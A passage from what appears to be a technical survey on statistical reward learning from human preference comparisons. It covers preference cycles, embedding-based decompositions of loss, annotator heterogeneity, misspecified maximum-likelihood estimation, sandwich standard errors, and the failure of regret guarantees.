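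Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, ask how such cycles interact with the network's representation. A reward computed from an embedding $\phi$ must give the same score to any two responses with the same embedding. Let $\tilde p_\phi$ be the pooled probability averaged over all pairs that the embedding cannot tell apart. The loss above the lowest possible value then splits exactly into two parts:

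$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p_\phi)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(\text{gap}))\big].$$

The embedding loss, on the left, comes from distinctions the embedding discards, while the agreement cost comes from preferences that it preserves but no single score can reproduce.

Their main theorem bounds the total from below by

$$2\,\mathbb E\big[(\bar p-\tilde p_\phi)^2\big]+\tfrac12\,\ell_\delta^2\,\bar P_\delta,\qquad \ell_\delta=\log\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}.$$

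Here $\bar P_\delta$ is a weighted share of response triples that form a cycle in which each response beats the next with probability at least $\tfrac12+\delta$. Around such a cycle the log-odds sum to at least $3\ell_\delta$ while the gaps sum to zero, so at least one gap must differ from its log-odds by at least $\ell_\delta$. The theorem requires that no fitted gap exceed the log-odds of $\tilde p_\phi$ in absolute value. If each richer embedding also preserves every distinction the poorer ones make, the first term cannot increase as the embedding becomes richer, while a lower bound on the cycle term rises.

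Under the same nesting condition, a richer embedding can reproduce every reward that a poorer one allows, so the lowest achievable loss never increases. The researchers' conclusion that an embedding can be too rich therefore does not follow from the theorem. In their introductory example, a cycle with win probabilities of two thirds, the excess loss is 0.057 per pair whether the embedding merges two of the responses or separates all three. It is all embedding loss in the first case and all agreement cost in the second.

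In experiments with simulated annotators, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embedding dimension increased, as the theory predicts. The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. With an exact fit and nested embeddings, the total could not rise with the dimension, so the rise must have another cause, such as incomplete optimization or embeddings that were not nested. The decomposition is still useful because it identifies a part of the loss that a larger network cannot remove.

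### When the pooled order is right

The pooled fit can rank responses correctly even when its probabilities are wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks them by average reward if all pairs are compared equally often, as in the Borda theorem, and each person's deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response. Some unusual distributions are exceptions. When all pairs are compared equally often, the order is also correct if annotators share one reward and differ only in how reliably they choose, as long as none of them tends to pick the worse response.

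The condition on deviations is plausible for idiosyncratic noise but much less plausible for the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found. An annotator who likes long answers will like most of them, so their deviations are correlated across responses.

A misspecified reward model can still rank most pairs correctly. Shirali and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled labels ranked 89.6 percent of test pairs in the same order as the average reward of the three types. This result comes from only one set of invented preferences.

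Information about annotators can improve on this. If one person of each type labels every pair, the odds that all of them choose A rather than all of them choosing B are

$$\frac{\prod_u\sigma(g_u)}{\prod_u\sigma(-g_u)}=e^{\sum_u g_u},$$

where $g_u$ is the gap for type $u$. A fit to the unanimous pairs alone therefore recovers the average gap. In the experiment, this raised agreement with the average reward from 89.6 to 93.9 percent.

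The method discards every pair on which the types disagree. With two types whose gaps are 2 and −10, it keeps only 12 percent of pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no consistent loss that trains the policy directly on such labels can use the pairs with disagreement. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results makes it possible to use those pairs.

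Separate models need enough data for each type of annotator. Dividing 50,000 comparisons among ten types leaves 5,000 for each, which is too few for the maximum-likelihood estimate to be finite with 4,096 normally distributed features, and individual annotators supply far fewer. A pooled model that is slightly wrong for everyone may therefore predict better than individual models that are correct in principle. Developers can reduce the amount of data needed by sharing features across people and estimating only a few weights for each person.

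Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that when annotators' types are unknown, comparisons of two responses are not enough to account for the differences among annotators, and preferences among three responses are necessary.

### Which guarantees survive

Halbert White showed in 1982 that, under regularity conditions, the MLE of a false model still converges to the member of the model class closest to the true distribution. For a linear reward, the finite-sample bound of Zhu and colleagues also holds if $\eta^*$ is replaced by $\eta^\dagger$, the weights whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the pooled ones on the compared pairs. The proof requires only that each label have the right pooled probability and be independent of the others, so the error relative to $\eta^\dagger$ still shrinks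 as $\sqrt{d/n}$. Luo and colleagues' division of the error into sampling error and approximation error holds as well, but the approximation error no longer disappears as the network grows.

Standard errors need correcting under misspecification because the curvature $H$ and the gradient covariance $S$ are generally no longer equal. The sandwich formula $H^{-1}SH^{-1}/n$ remains valid in large samples. When annotators supply several labels each, computing $S$ requires first summing the gradients within each annotator, because one person's choices are correlated.

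Suppose 100 annotators from the population divided 60 to 40 each judge ten pairs like A and B. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.06 for the fitted gap of 0.11. Treating annotators as the independent units gives a standard error of 0.18, so the data are insufficient to tell which response the pooled population prefers.

A corrected interval is still an interval for $r^\dagger$. With a million independent comparisons from that population, it would run from about 0.110 to 0.118, while the average gap is −2.8. The regret guarantees fail for the same reason. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward chooses A and loses 2.8 units of average reward each time, however large the dataset. Pessimism does not help, because its guarantee requires the plausible set to contain the true weights, and that set shrinks around the wrong value. The bound for a finite list of candidates also fails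 in its original form, because its proof requires one candidate to have the true probabilities.

If the model is false, the limit $r^\dagger$ also changes when the policy improves, because pairs from the new policy change the weights in the average that defines it. A refitted reward model can then reverse its ranking of two old responses even though no annotator has changed their mind. If the model is correct, the new pairs add information about the same reward.
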